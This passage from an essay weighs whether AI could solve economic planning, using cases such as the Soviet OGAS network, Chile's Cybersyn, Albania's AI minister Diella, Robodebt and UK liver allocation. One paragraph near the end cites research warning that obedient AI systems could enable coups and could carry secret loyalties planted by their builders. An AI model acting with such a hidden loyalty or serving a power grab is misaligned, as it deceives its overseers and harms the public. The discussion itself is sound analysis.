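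A deeper objection, which goes back to Mises, is that planners can know how to make something without knowing whether that method is worth using. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computing power can't replace the competition through which firms discover which methods are worthwhile. They compare the new proposals to old wine in "an irrelevant new bottle" in a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*.

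Dapprich and Greenwood reply that planners can give a computer many methods of production and let it find the economical ones. If it can choose between making pipes from copper and from plastic, the scarcity of copper elsewhere will affect the choice. That answers the objection for any method somebody has entered, but a computer can't select a method nobody has thought of. They agree that a planned economy would need some way to encourage invention. They suggest that local engineers could use shadow prices to see which materials are worth saving, but are less sure what would motivate the engineers to try.

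### Can a machine learn know-how?

Even a complete set of records would leave out tacit knowledge. Boettke and colleagues draw on the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that excellent swimmers may be able to describe only roughly what they do. They think noticing a business opportunity is a similar skill. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle may be unable to describe the missing piece but recognise it on sight, and an entrepreneur may similarly recognise an unmet need. If one planning board replaced thousands of firms, fewer people would be looking for unmet needs.

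Machine learning weakens one part of this argument. Engineers train the neural networks in self-driving cars to recognise cyclists from examples, without having to write down what a cyclist looks like. So a machine can acquire some skills that nobody can put into words. But it needs examples, which are easier to collect for some skills than for others. A company could record thousands of welds and which of them later cracked, but it would be harder to record how a shopkeeper senses that her customers are getting bored with what she sells.

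Boettke and colleagues also argue that, because firms can use AI too, many firms with powerful computers will always use more knowledge between them than one planner with a powerful computer. This argument doesn't depend on what machines can learn. But "always" is too strong, because firms hide knowledge from each other. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that a company may see that a rival produces more cheaply without being able to find out how, whereas a planner could send the rival's engineers to help.

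The firms might also become less independent than the argument requires. In Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether markets would still spread the use of information if a few companies built the AI that everyone relied on. He named Google and Microsoft, and imagined much of humanity getting its information from the same model. If a thousand firms consult one model about what customers want, they may all miss the same opportunity. Acemoglu still wanted economic decisions to be decentralised, but he thought this might now require regulation, which people have often opposed with Hayek's arguments.

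The economist Lynne Kiesling doubts that learning from examples is enough. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, published in Knowledge Problem, she distinguishes *computation*, or processing data, from *calculation*, or judging what is worth giving up for what. She thinks data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge, which includes perception and judgment. She also quotes the management scholar Stephen Phelan, who argues that machines make poor entrepreneurs because no outcome matters to them: "Humans tell the AI what to care about."

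Phelan treats the lack of a stake in the result as a handicap, which is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to plan because it has no stake. But he and Kiesling may be asking for more than a planner needs. A nurse can learn how much pain a patient will accept in return for staying alert, even if she has never felt that pain. An AI might similarly learn what people would give up, even if it wants nothing itself, but it would have to observe their choices or ask them.

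### What happens when the purchases stop

Sandbu thinks AI could eventually learn enough to do without prices. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* quotes his suggestion that AI could predict "who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost" better than prices can summarise. This hostile reply lists many things an AI would struggle to find out, such as how much someone values an hour of leisure today, which may differ from how much she valued it yesterday. What can be produced also changes, as machines break and workers find better ways to use them.

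Its strongest point is that a planner that replaces markets also ends the transactions it learns from. Suppose an AI studies millions of car sales and learns which families will pay extra for a larger boot. If it then starts allocating the cars itself, the sales stop. Its forecasts may be good for a year, but ten years later it will be relying on prices paid for cars that nobody makes any more.

Planners could avoid some of this by keeping the shops. Cottrell and Cockshott propose this, and Dapprich proposes a similar system in which people buy goods with tokens. The AI would still see what people choose, and Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that machine learning could then forecast demand from past purchases. The objection is stronger for capital goods. A planner can learn from engineers' records what a machine has done so far, but not what a buyer with an untested idea would have risked on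 it.

Forecasts of what consumers want have limits too. Boettke and colleagues discuss a computer scientist's argument that planning is feasible because most people share priorities such as food, shelter and a phone. They reply that everyone wants shelter, but one family would give up a bedroom for a garden and another would do the reverse. A planner that kept the shops could observe many such choices, but some preferences may not exist until people have to choose. Cockshott and Cottrell give the example of Christmas shopping, where many people can't say what they will buy until they see the goods and the prices. This is a problem for Sandbu, since an AI can't learn preferences that people haven't formed yet.

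The planner could instead ask people what they need, but this invites *strategic reporting*, which means misstating one's needs, costs or preferences to get a better allocation. If a hospital gets beds in proportion to the patients it expects, its manager has a reason to overstate that number. A buyer in a market has less reason to exaggerate because she has to pay for what she asks for. Cockshott and Cottrell also recognised this problem. In a line that P2P Foundation reprints, they wrote that a planner needs measures that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information".

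### A central computer that works

The United States already has a large industry in which a central computer allocates the product. Streetwise Professor describes how regional operators run auctions for electricity, and compares them to the market socialism of Lange and the economist Abba Lerner:

1. Power producers offer electricity at stated prices, and buyers bid for it. Offers and bids vary by place and by hour, and sometimes by periods as short as five minutes.
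2. The operator feeds them into an optimisation program, which decides which power stations will run and who will receive the power.
3. The operator updates these decisions as conditions change.

An invented example shows the principle:

| Participant | Amount (megawatts) | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm offers | 100 | $5 |
| Gas plant offers | 100 | $40 |
| Oil plant offers | 100 | $120 |
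| Town bids for | 200 | up to $500 |
| Factory bids for | 50 | up to $100 |

The program runs the wind farm and the gas plant, and gives all their power to the town. It leaves the oil plant off, because oil power costs more than the factory will pay. If the wind drops and the wind farm can supply only 60 megawatts, the program turns on the oil plant to provide the other 40.

These auctions are good evidence that a central computer can run a complicated industry almost minute by minute. But the computer relies on people who stand to gain or lose for the information that the gas plant can generate power for $40, or that the factory would rather shut down for an hour than pay $120. An owner who offers power for less than it costs to generate may lose money, and one who asks too much may sell nothing, although a company with few rivals can sometimes profit by overcharging. Electricity is also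 unusually simple to plan, because a megawatt-hour from a wind farm can power the same things as one from an oil plant.

The program takes its values from the bids as well. Suppose the town is poor and can pay only $90. On a windy day the factory now gets its 50 megawatts first, and the town gets 150 instead of 200. Better forecasts of wind and demand would not change that. Someone would have to change the rule to put homes before the factory.

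AI may be as useful to bidders in such auctions as to the operator. Mises Wire's *AI-Managed Renewable Energy Is a Shell Game*, which criticizes the idea, retells Kiesling's story of a family whose AI agent finds the cheapest electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. The agent would know when the family needs its car without having to tell a central planner why.

### A simulated contest

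A recent simulation appears to give planners a clear victory. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes a program that creates imaginary economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3% and works out what each sector should produce. In the first of two market designs, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The second has smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. The program gives each system a loss score, and lower is better:

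| | Planner | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, ten economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss, five further economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |

The planner won in all fifteen. In a simulated fuel crisis it left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% and 67% in the two markets. But Fernández Salguero warns that this doesn't show planning would be better in reality, and he lists the choices that favoured the planner:

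- In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm in them, and no firm could move in. The planner set a target for every sector.
- The planner knew which products were needed to make which others, and how much each sector could produce. The firms did not use the table of inputs, though they also didn't have to buy the inputs.
- The planner had a rule to meet at least 94% of demand in essential sectors where capacity allowed. Unmet essential demand counted towards the loss, but the markets had no such rule.
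- The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero from the start.
- Several of the program's checks on its own fairness would have passed whatever happened.
- Four of the five further economies were of the same types as the first ten.

Hayek asked how a planner would get its information. The program supplies much of that information, so the planner's victory is weak evidence against him. The program's test of strategic reporting has a similar flaw. People who exaggerated their needs did worse than they would have by telling the truth, and an audit caught 91% of them. But the program gave the auditor a good estimate of each person's needs in advance, and a planner with access to that estimate would have little need for people's reports.

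The loss score also depends on value judgments. It is a weighted sum of eleven items: unmet essential demand, all unmet demand, inequality between groups, poor quality, corruption, violations of rights, failures of transport and supply, lack of innovation, environmental damage, unstable prices and the cost of administration. Somebody had to choose these items, leave out others such as leisure time, and set a scale for each. Fernández Salguero admits that nothing in the evidence makes a unit of corruption equal to a unit of pollution.

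The program tried 25 sets of random weights, though it generally gave extra weight to essential needs and rights. The planner beat the second market under all 25, so if the comparison had been fair, people could have agreed on the planner despite weighing the items differently. But someone who thinks no increase in output can make up for a violation of rights would not have agreed, because adding up the items lets more output offset the violation. Fernández Salguero suggests rejecting any outcome that violates basic rights before comparing the rest. This would be a reasonable rule, but it is also a judgment about what matters.

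### If the AI knew what everyone wanted

AI could plausibly give a planner much of the knowledge Hayek thought a planner would lack. It can combine records from millions of workplaces, recalculate a plan quickly when they change, learn some skills from examples and forecast demand for things people buy regularly. It is less likely to supply facts that people have a reason to hide, or to predict wants that people discover only when they choose. Where AI succeeds, separate firms and households could often use it too, so better AI doesn't by itself make a single planner the best choice.

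Acemoglu thought it "a very big if" whether an AI could do everything a market does, but he argued that even this would not be enough. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin knew enough to allocate grain properly but used the information to take as much grain as possible from the region. Better information would have made him more effective at taking it.

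Stalin was not disinterested, so the famine can't show what an impartial planner would do with perfect knowledge. Cottrell and Cockshott, who want planning to work, discuss a better example in the 1993 paper, a proposal to generate electricity from the tides by building a barrage across the Severn estuary in Britain. The barrage would be expensive at first but would provide almost free power decades later. Whether it looks worthwhile depends largely on the *discount rate*, the percentage by which planners reduce the value of a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. At 8% a year, £100 worth of electricity in thirty years counts for about £10 today, and at 2% about £55.

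An AI that knew everything about the estuary and the people who live near it could prevent a lot of pointless argument. If it showed that mud would block the turbines within ten years, most supporters would probably change their minds. But suppose the barrage would work. One resident wants to pay more now so that people not yet born will have cheap power, while her neighbour thinks families who can't heat their homes this winter should come first. The AI could report both views perfectly and still not know which discount rate to use. Cottrell and Cockshott call such questions matters of judgment, "not reducible to one-dimensional maximization", and count it as a virtue of socialism that it can treat them that way.

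## Does removing officials remove self-interest?

An AI with no interests of its own would still rely on people to supply its data, choose its settings and carry out its plans, and those people may have a lot to gain. For example, before a computer could assess the Severn barrage, someone would have to enter a discount rate, and that person might own shares in a turbine manufacturer. When the Soviet Union, Chile and Albania set out to give computers some of the work of officials, self-interest affected the process at different points.

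### A network that needed the ministries' consent

From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, designed a computer network, known by its Russian initials OGAS, to help run the whole Soviet economy. SOFE's economists hoped to supply its software. Benjamin Peters describes a three-level pyramid in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). Up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices would send figures by telephone line to about 200 centres in the larger cities, which would feed one main centre in Moscow. Planners could then learn of shortages without waiting for paper reports. Glushkov expected the system to cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and to earn back about five times as much.

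An earlier case suggested how officials might react. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed that civilian planners use military computers when the army didn't need them. The army refused, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership.

Glushkov's plan reached the Politburo on 1 October 1970, when both the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued that the country should start with simpler uses of computers, like one he had seen at a poultry farm near Minsk, where a computer switched lights and music on and off to make the hens lay more eggs. Peters also repeats a rumour that Garbuzov opposed the plan because the network would belong to the Central Statistical Administration, a rival of his ministry, and that he had warned Kosygin he would wreck any reform on those terms. The Politburo approved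 a much weaker version. Over the next decade ministries and factories built computer centres of their own, many of which could not exchange data.

Peters concludes that Soviet officials competed like rival capitalists over a project that needed cooperation. Some of the evidence is gossip, and much of what historians know about the meeting comes from Glushkov, who was on the losing side. Garbuzov, as finance minister, could also have had honest doubts about spending 20 billion roubles on an untried system. But a government that wants to replace self-interested officials usually needs their agreement, and Garbuzov could stop the network without showing that it would fail.

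### What the factories reported

Even a finished OGAS would have depended on data from factory managers. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former managers who had left the country. They told him that managers routinely understated what their factories could produce and ordered more materials than they needed.

They had good reasons. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month and its target is 100. If the manager makes 120, he gets his bonus, but the planners raise next year's target to 120 and he may miss it. If he makes 102, he gets much the same bonus and keeps an easy target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The manager needn't be greedy, since a missed target could also cost his workers their bonuses.

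Some officials faked success, and a faster network would only have brought their false figures to Moscow sooner. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Party leader in the Ryazan region, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state in a single year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials bought meat in other regions to pass off as their own. Larionov announced that he had kept his promise and received one of the country's highest honours. The following year deliveries collapsed, and he died, apparently by suicide.

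A modern AI could catch some of this by comparing a region's reports with its rail freight or satellite pictures of its herds. Hidden capacity is harder to detect, because the factory that reports 102 tractors really did make 102, and its records will match its report.

Soviet planners also tried paying managers to be honest. The economist Martin Weitzman (1976) analysed a bonus scheme from the early 1970s in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. The planners set a provisional target, the manager replied with a pledge, and his bonus depended on both. With invented rates, the extra bonus might be:

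- plus 10 roubles for each tractor pledged above the provisional target;
- plus 5 roubles for each tractor made beyond the pledge;
- minus 15 roubles for each tractor short of the pledge.

For the manager who can make 120 tractors and has a provisional target of 100, this gives:

| Pledge | For the pledge | For output above or below it | Extra bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +100 | 100 |
| 120 | +200 | 0 | **200** |
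| 140 | +400 | −300 | 100 |

The honest pledge pays best, as it does whenever the rate for pledging lies between the other two. This is an ingenious answer to Hayek's problem, because the planners learn the factory's capacity without inspecting it. But it works only if they don't later use what they learn against the manager. If they make 120 next year's provisional target, he collects his 200 roubles once and then has to work at full capacity for no extra pay. A planner that never forgets anything would have to convince the manager that it would ignore what it had learned.

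### Chile's telex machines

Chile's government built a smaller system and used part of it. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over hundreds of firms. Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency CORFO, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Eden Medina (2011) describes their work, Project Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*.

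Chile had few computers, so Beer planned around one mainframe and a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over a wire. Factories would report daily on about a dozen things, such as output, fuel, raw materials and absent workers. Engineers turned the reports into ratios, so that the same program could handle cement and canned fish. Suppose a mill makes 80 tonnes a day, could make 100 with its present equipment and could make 125 if somebody removed its bottlenecks:

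productivity = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8

latency = 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8

performance = 80 ÷ 125 = 0.64

A statistical program compared each new figure with its forecast and judged whether a fall was temporary or the start of a trend. If the fall looked serious, the factory's managers got an alert first and had a set time to solve the problem themselves. The alert went to the committee for their industry only if they failed, and then to CORFO if necessary. Beer meant this rule to protect the factories' independence, since the government would hear about a problem only when the people closest to it could not fix it. He also designed a futuristic operations room in Santiago, where officials would study the economy from swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, but it remained a prototype.

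The telex network had its most important use in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike after the government proposed a state transport company in the far south. Shopkeepers, doctors and other professionals joined them. Chile moved much of its food and fuel by road, so the strike could have brought down the government. Officials used the telexes to find out which roads were open, where trucks were available and which factories were running short. Medina reports that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Beer later wrote that a senior minister thought the government would have fallen without it. The telexes did not end the strike, which lasted until November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet.

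The strike was partly a clash of interests. The truckers owned their vehicles and feared losing their livelihoods, and the government wanted to stay in power. The CIA was secretly funding Allende's opponents, and its money may have helped the strikers. But many people on both sides also disagreed about what a just economy would look like. A doctor who owned no truck could sincerely believe that nationalisation threatened everyone's freedom, and a factory worker could sincerely believe that a few owners should not be able to starve a city. An impartial planner might have calmed some truckers by guaranteeing them an income, but it could not have satisfied both the doctor and the worker about who should own the trucks.

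The network helped one side in this dispute. It could match an idle truck to a load of flour regardless of anyone's view of the strike, but government officials chose the loads.

Beer had wanted ordinary people to have some control too. Workers were supposed to help draw the models of their own factories, because they knew how the work was done. In practice, Medina found, engineers dealt mostly with managers. Beer also proposed a dial that citizens could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" while they watched politicians on television, with everyone able to see the total. The government never introduced it. The dial would have given quick feedback, but a viewer who thought Allende's reforms were too slow and one who thought they were too fast would both have turned it to "unhappy".

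By 1973 Beer was dismayed that officials wanted to use his telexes and statistics to raise output but had little interest in the rest of his system. In his paper *On Decybernation*, he warned that his tools could become instruments of oppression if people used them separately. Changing the escalation rule could turn a design that gave factories their independence into one that gave the government in Santiago tighter control over them. General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project that September.

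### The minister without interests

Albania's promise was much bolder than Chile's. In September 2025 it named an AI minister, Diella, to "manage and award all public tenders", according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). A week later Diella gave a three-minute speech to parliament, appearing on two large screens as an animated woman in traditional dress. "True I have no citizenship, but I have no personal ambition or interests either," the avatar said, according to Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025). Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

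The claim about interests is plausible as far as it goes, since a chatbot has no relatives with construction companies. But Diella addressed parliament only because Rama, a party leader, gave it his speaking time. In his address, published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama said that the president's decree included Diella "as part of my responsibility", and that his speaking time was the only moment when it could address parliament.

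Three months later, the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), the state agency that built Diella, were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that the group chose the winners in advance and used threats and violence to make rival firms withdraw their appeals.

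The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Myrta's *Ermal Beqiri* (2026), and French police had by then arrested one of the alleged ringleaders. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) had reported that the two officials faced charges but that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. By that month there were orders to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. Myrta also reports a bidder's claim that men dressed as police abducted him in August 2025 to make him drop his complaints. No court has tested these allegations.

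The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, so the case is no evidence that anyone tampered with it. But the alleged scheme would have been hard for an impartial machine to defeat. Suppose an honest firm offers to build a database for €1 million, and a gang's firm asks for €1.5 million. The gang frightens off the honest firm and has a friend submit a sham bid of €1.6 million. A machine that compares the remaining bids perfectly will choose the gang's. To do better, it would have to detect that the honest firm had withdrawn and find out why. An AI might well spot sham bids by their patterns, but it would need access to the evidence and permission to look for it.

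A New York Times report, reprinted by Alfapress as *New York Times: Diella's creators accused of corruption*, raised the question of whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore signs of corruption. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in it, says that only time will tell. He adds in Albania's favour that the government had not interfered in the investigation and that the accused "were exposed, and not hidden".

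### What Diella decides

Reports disagree about how much Diella does. Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister* says that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. The article gets details wrong, including the year of Diella's launch, and the analysts' assessment is hard to reconcile with the Albanian government's account. Rama announced in November 2026 that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, in a speech that the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026) dates the presentation to 17 November. Rama said that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, from writing technical specifications to evaluating bids.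 It would also gather a firm's papers from more than 40 public registers so that the firm didn't have to. According to the agency's summary, people would still make the decisions.

Even the starting date is unclear. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the government's account of a speech by the economy minister, says she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her saying it would start "within autumn". By either account, Diella was not awarding all public tenders a year after Rama gave it the job.

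The law gives Diella no power to do so either. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by 39 opposition members to annul the decrees behind the appointment. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. In the ruling, printed in Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri* (2026), the court found no actual constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, finds that 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow the use of AI without making clear who answers for it, and warns that AI could repeat existing patterns of corruption.

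According to government figures in Rama's speech, contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. If that is right, people achieved most of the improvement with ordinary laws and software before Diella existed, which supports the case for reform more than the case for AI. The count would miss a tender in which three bidders had agreed beforehand which of them would win.

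### Why an honest planner still hears lies

Suppose Albania, or any other country, had an AI with incorruptible builders. It would still have to ask people things, and they could gain by misleading it. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved how general this problem is. They considered any rule that takes everyone's ranking of the options and selects one option. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* says that if people may hold any ranking, and at least three options can win, then one of two things is true:

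- somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking; or
- the rule has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The theorem is a close relative of Arrow's, and a cleverer program can't get round it either.

A small case shows how the lie works. Three villages rank four projects, and the planner gives three points to a first choice, two to a second, one to a third and none to a fourth:

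| | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village 1 | Clinic | School | Road | Bridge |
| Village 2 | Clinic | School | Road | Bridge |
| Village 3, honest | School | Clinic | Road | Bridge |
| Village 3, strategic | School | Road | Bridge | Clinic |

If everyone is honest, the clinic gets 8 points and the school 7, so the planner builds the clinic. If village 3 falsely ranks the clinic last, the clinic drops to 6 points and the school wins. The planner has treated all three villages identically and has no stake in the result, but it builds the school, which was not most villages' first choice.

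The mayor of Village 3 may lie for unselfish reasons, convinced that the school would do the most good for all three villages. The theorem concerns what people prefer, whatever their reasons, so it applies to Kavka's angels too unless they refuse to lie. A conflict of value can therefore lead to strategic reporting even where there is no conflict of interest.

Selfishness can make it easier to get people to state their preferences honestly. If people care only about their own share, a planner with ten different flats to give away can draw names from a hat and let each person choose from what is left. Nobody gains by choosing a flat other than their favourite, because nobody minds who gets the others. Once people have views about the whole distribution, such as whether families should come first, a person with an early turn might take a less preferred flat to influence what is left for others.

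The theorem also doesn't apply in some other situations. If the three bears report their ideal temperatures and the planner always chooses the middle one, Papa can't make the porridge hotter by exaggerating, because his ideal is already above the middle. The planner may also have good enough records that it doesn't need to ask. And lying often takes skill, since village 3 had to guess how the others would vote. This difficulty may have protected many real voting systems from manipulation, though villages with their own AI advisers could more easily find lies that help them.

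### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also make honesty each person's best strategy. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a family of payment schemes that do this, now called *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* or VCG. The planner asks everyone how much each option is worth to them, picks the option with the largest total, and charges each person for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

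Suppose a town must choose between a clinic and a school. Ana would pay $60 to have the clinic instead of the school, and Cora would pay $10. Ben would pay $50 to have the school. The clinic wins by $70 to $50. Without Ana, the school would have won by $50 to $10, so her report costs the others a net $40, and she pays that amount. Cora pays nothing, because the clinic would have won without her. If Ben exaggerates and says $80, the school wins, but he has to pay $70 for something worth $50 to him. Ana gains nothing by exaggerating either, since her payment depends only on what the others say.

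This solves the problem of the mayor who lies, provided he can pay and nobody conspires with him. But Ben may have said $50 because he is poor, and the scheme, like a market, treats his need as smaller than Ana's because he would pay less. The planner also can't give Ana's $40 to Ben as compensation, because he would then claim $69, still lose, and collect $59. The money has to leave the group, which makes the group poorer.

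Friends can also cheat together. Suppose the clinic is worth only $20 to Ana and $10 to Cora, so the school should win. If each of them claims $100, the clinic wins by $200 to $50. Neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have beaten Ben's. These schemes are weakest against this kind of collusion, such as that of the alleged ring of bidders in Albania.

They also require people to trust whoever runs them, because a payment scheme that makes it safe for bidders to tell the truth can give the operator a reason to lie. In the simplest version, an auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner owes $60. An auctioneer who keeps the proceeds could invent a bid of $95, and the winner might never know. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) analyses this temptation.

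Finally, VCG picks the option that people would pay the most for in total. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first has no reason to accept that objective.

### Where automation did cut theft

Automation can still reduce corruption. Some of the best evidence comes from India, where officials often kept part of the money meant for poor households. In *Building State Capacity*, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2016) studied a scheme in Andhra Pradesh that paid wages and pensions through cards linked to people's fingerprints. Across an area with about 19 million people, the state chose at random which subdistricts got the cards early and which got them later. The researchers compared what the government had paid out in wages for public works with what households said they had received. The cards reduced the share of wages that went missing by roughly 40% and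 sped up payments. The great majority of recipients preferred the new system.

Another experiment, in the state of Bihar, dealt directly with strategic reporting. Local officials used to receive money for public works based on their forecasts, which gave them a reason to forecast high. The new system sent the money electronically, based on the wages they had recorded as due, and bypassed several layers of administration. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, found that spending fell, while households reported as much work and pay as before. The payrolls listed fewer invented households, and officials' declared wealth declined. This is some of the most direct evidence that changing how money is allocated can reduce the role of self-interest.

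The evidence on procurement is more mixed. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Sean Lewis-Faupel, Yusuf Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied what happened when India and Indonesia moved tenders online. It found no sign that governments paid less, but Indian roads got better and Indonesian projects finished with less delay. More of the winning bidders also came from outside the area, which suggests that local favourites had lost some of their advantage.

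Removing discretion can also do harm. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that gave some procurement officers more freedom from the auditors who checked their purchases. These officers paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. In many cases, slow approvals had apparently been wasting more money than the officers would have stolen.

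Fingerprint checks for subsidised food had a worse result in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Muralidharan and colleagues (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that the checks alone did not reduce theft, and that households without a registered identity number lost about a tenth of their benefits. When the government later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that genuine recipients got. The fingerprint system's design built in an answer to a question of values, namely how many eligible families should go short to stop a given amount of theft.

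In the successful cases, the machines only checked identities, moved money and made bids visible. Legislators had already decided who was entitled to wages or pensions, so it was clear who should receive the money. The results support the hope that automation can stop officials taking what the rules give to others. They can't show what would happen if a machine, or its owner, wrote the rules.

### Whoever sets the aim

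Automated systems can favour the agency that runs them, as one did in Australia's welfare department at claimants' expense. From 2015 to 2019 the department used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find claimants who had earned more than they had declared. The program took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student lived on benefits for six months and then earned $26,000 in a job. The program would calculate her income as $1,000 a fortnight all year, and the department would ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. The department demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people without a lawful basis. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

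An impartial machine can still favor one side if its instructions do. The program had no motive to harm the student, and no official kept her money. But the government wanted to save money and used the program to do so, even if it meant that claimants had to prove their innocence.

More than one party may give those instructions. OpenAI supplies Diella's language models through Microsoft's cloud service, AKSHI writes the scripts that govern its answers, and Rama is responsible for it under the decree. If Diella ever scores tenders, a minister could favour a friend by changing how many points a bid gets for experience, and a supplier could change the underlying model. Publishing the scoring formula would let losing bidders check for such changes, but it would also show every bidder how to write a bid that scores well.

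Self-interested officials don't all want the same thing, which gives them one advantage over a machine that does as it is told. Madison thought angels would need no government, but for everyone else he relied on these differences, writing in the same essay that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A clerk can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or report a superior in the hope of getting his job. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation, and that a leader with enough obedient AI systems might no longer need it. The paper also warns that whoever builds such systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard for others to detect.

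Aligning the AI with its owner makes this worse if the owner is corrupt. Aligning it with the law is safer, but somebody still has to interpret the law and test whether the AI follows it. In Albania, rival bidders complained about the tenders and an independent prosecutor took up the case. AKSHI also runs the platform citizens use to deal with the rest of the state. If prosecutors came to rely on an AI to search for corruption, they would need one that the agency under investigation could not reprogram.

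## Organs and school timetables: disputes where the allocator gains nothing

If the allegations in Albania are true, the people who ran the tenders had a lot to gain from them. The statisticians behind Britain's liver allocation score gain nothing from the choice of who receives a liver, and the researchers who calculated a new timetable for Boston's schools had no obvious stake in which school opened first. The score and the timetable still provoked angry disputes, as did the score that ranks Americans who need a lung transplant.

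### What the British liver score measures

In 2023 about 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until 2018 each region allocated its own livers, mainly by how ill patients were. Now a computer ranks adults across the country whenever a suitable liver becomes available. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. Doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets the others.

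Before choosing a formula, the health service had to choose a goal. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped to consult patients about the scheme, describes three that it considered:

- **Need:** the people likely to die soonest go first.
- **Utility:** the people likely to live longest after a transplant go first.
- **Benefit:** the people who would gain the most extra life from a transplant go first.

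The Trust says that all three matter but that each would pick a different person. The health service chose benefit. It had some evidence for this, since a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* found that allocating by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and save the most years of life. The resulting formula is:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

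The program estimates both numbers from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

One might expect this to favour the young, who have more years to gain. In practice it does the reverse. A model based on about 1,800 patients from Scotland's transplant unit gives these medians:

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
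| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual British measure of liver disease. But the program predicts that younger patients will survive longer without a new liver, and it counts only the first five years of survival. Suppose a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 15 with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without it and 35 with it. Over five years, the transplant would give the older patient four extra years and the younger patient two. Over their whole lives, it would give the older patient 14 extra years and the younger patient 32.

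Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the five-year limit to a lack of data on longer survival. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned about the limit's effect on the young. The limit also undermined the health service's chosen goal. Most patients can expect to live for about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, so the half of the formula that measures survival after a transplant hardly distinguishes between them, and the program ranks people mostly by need.

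### What patients objected to

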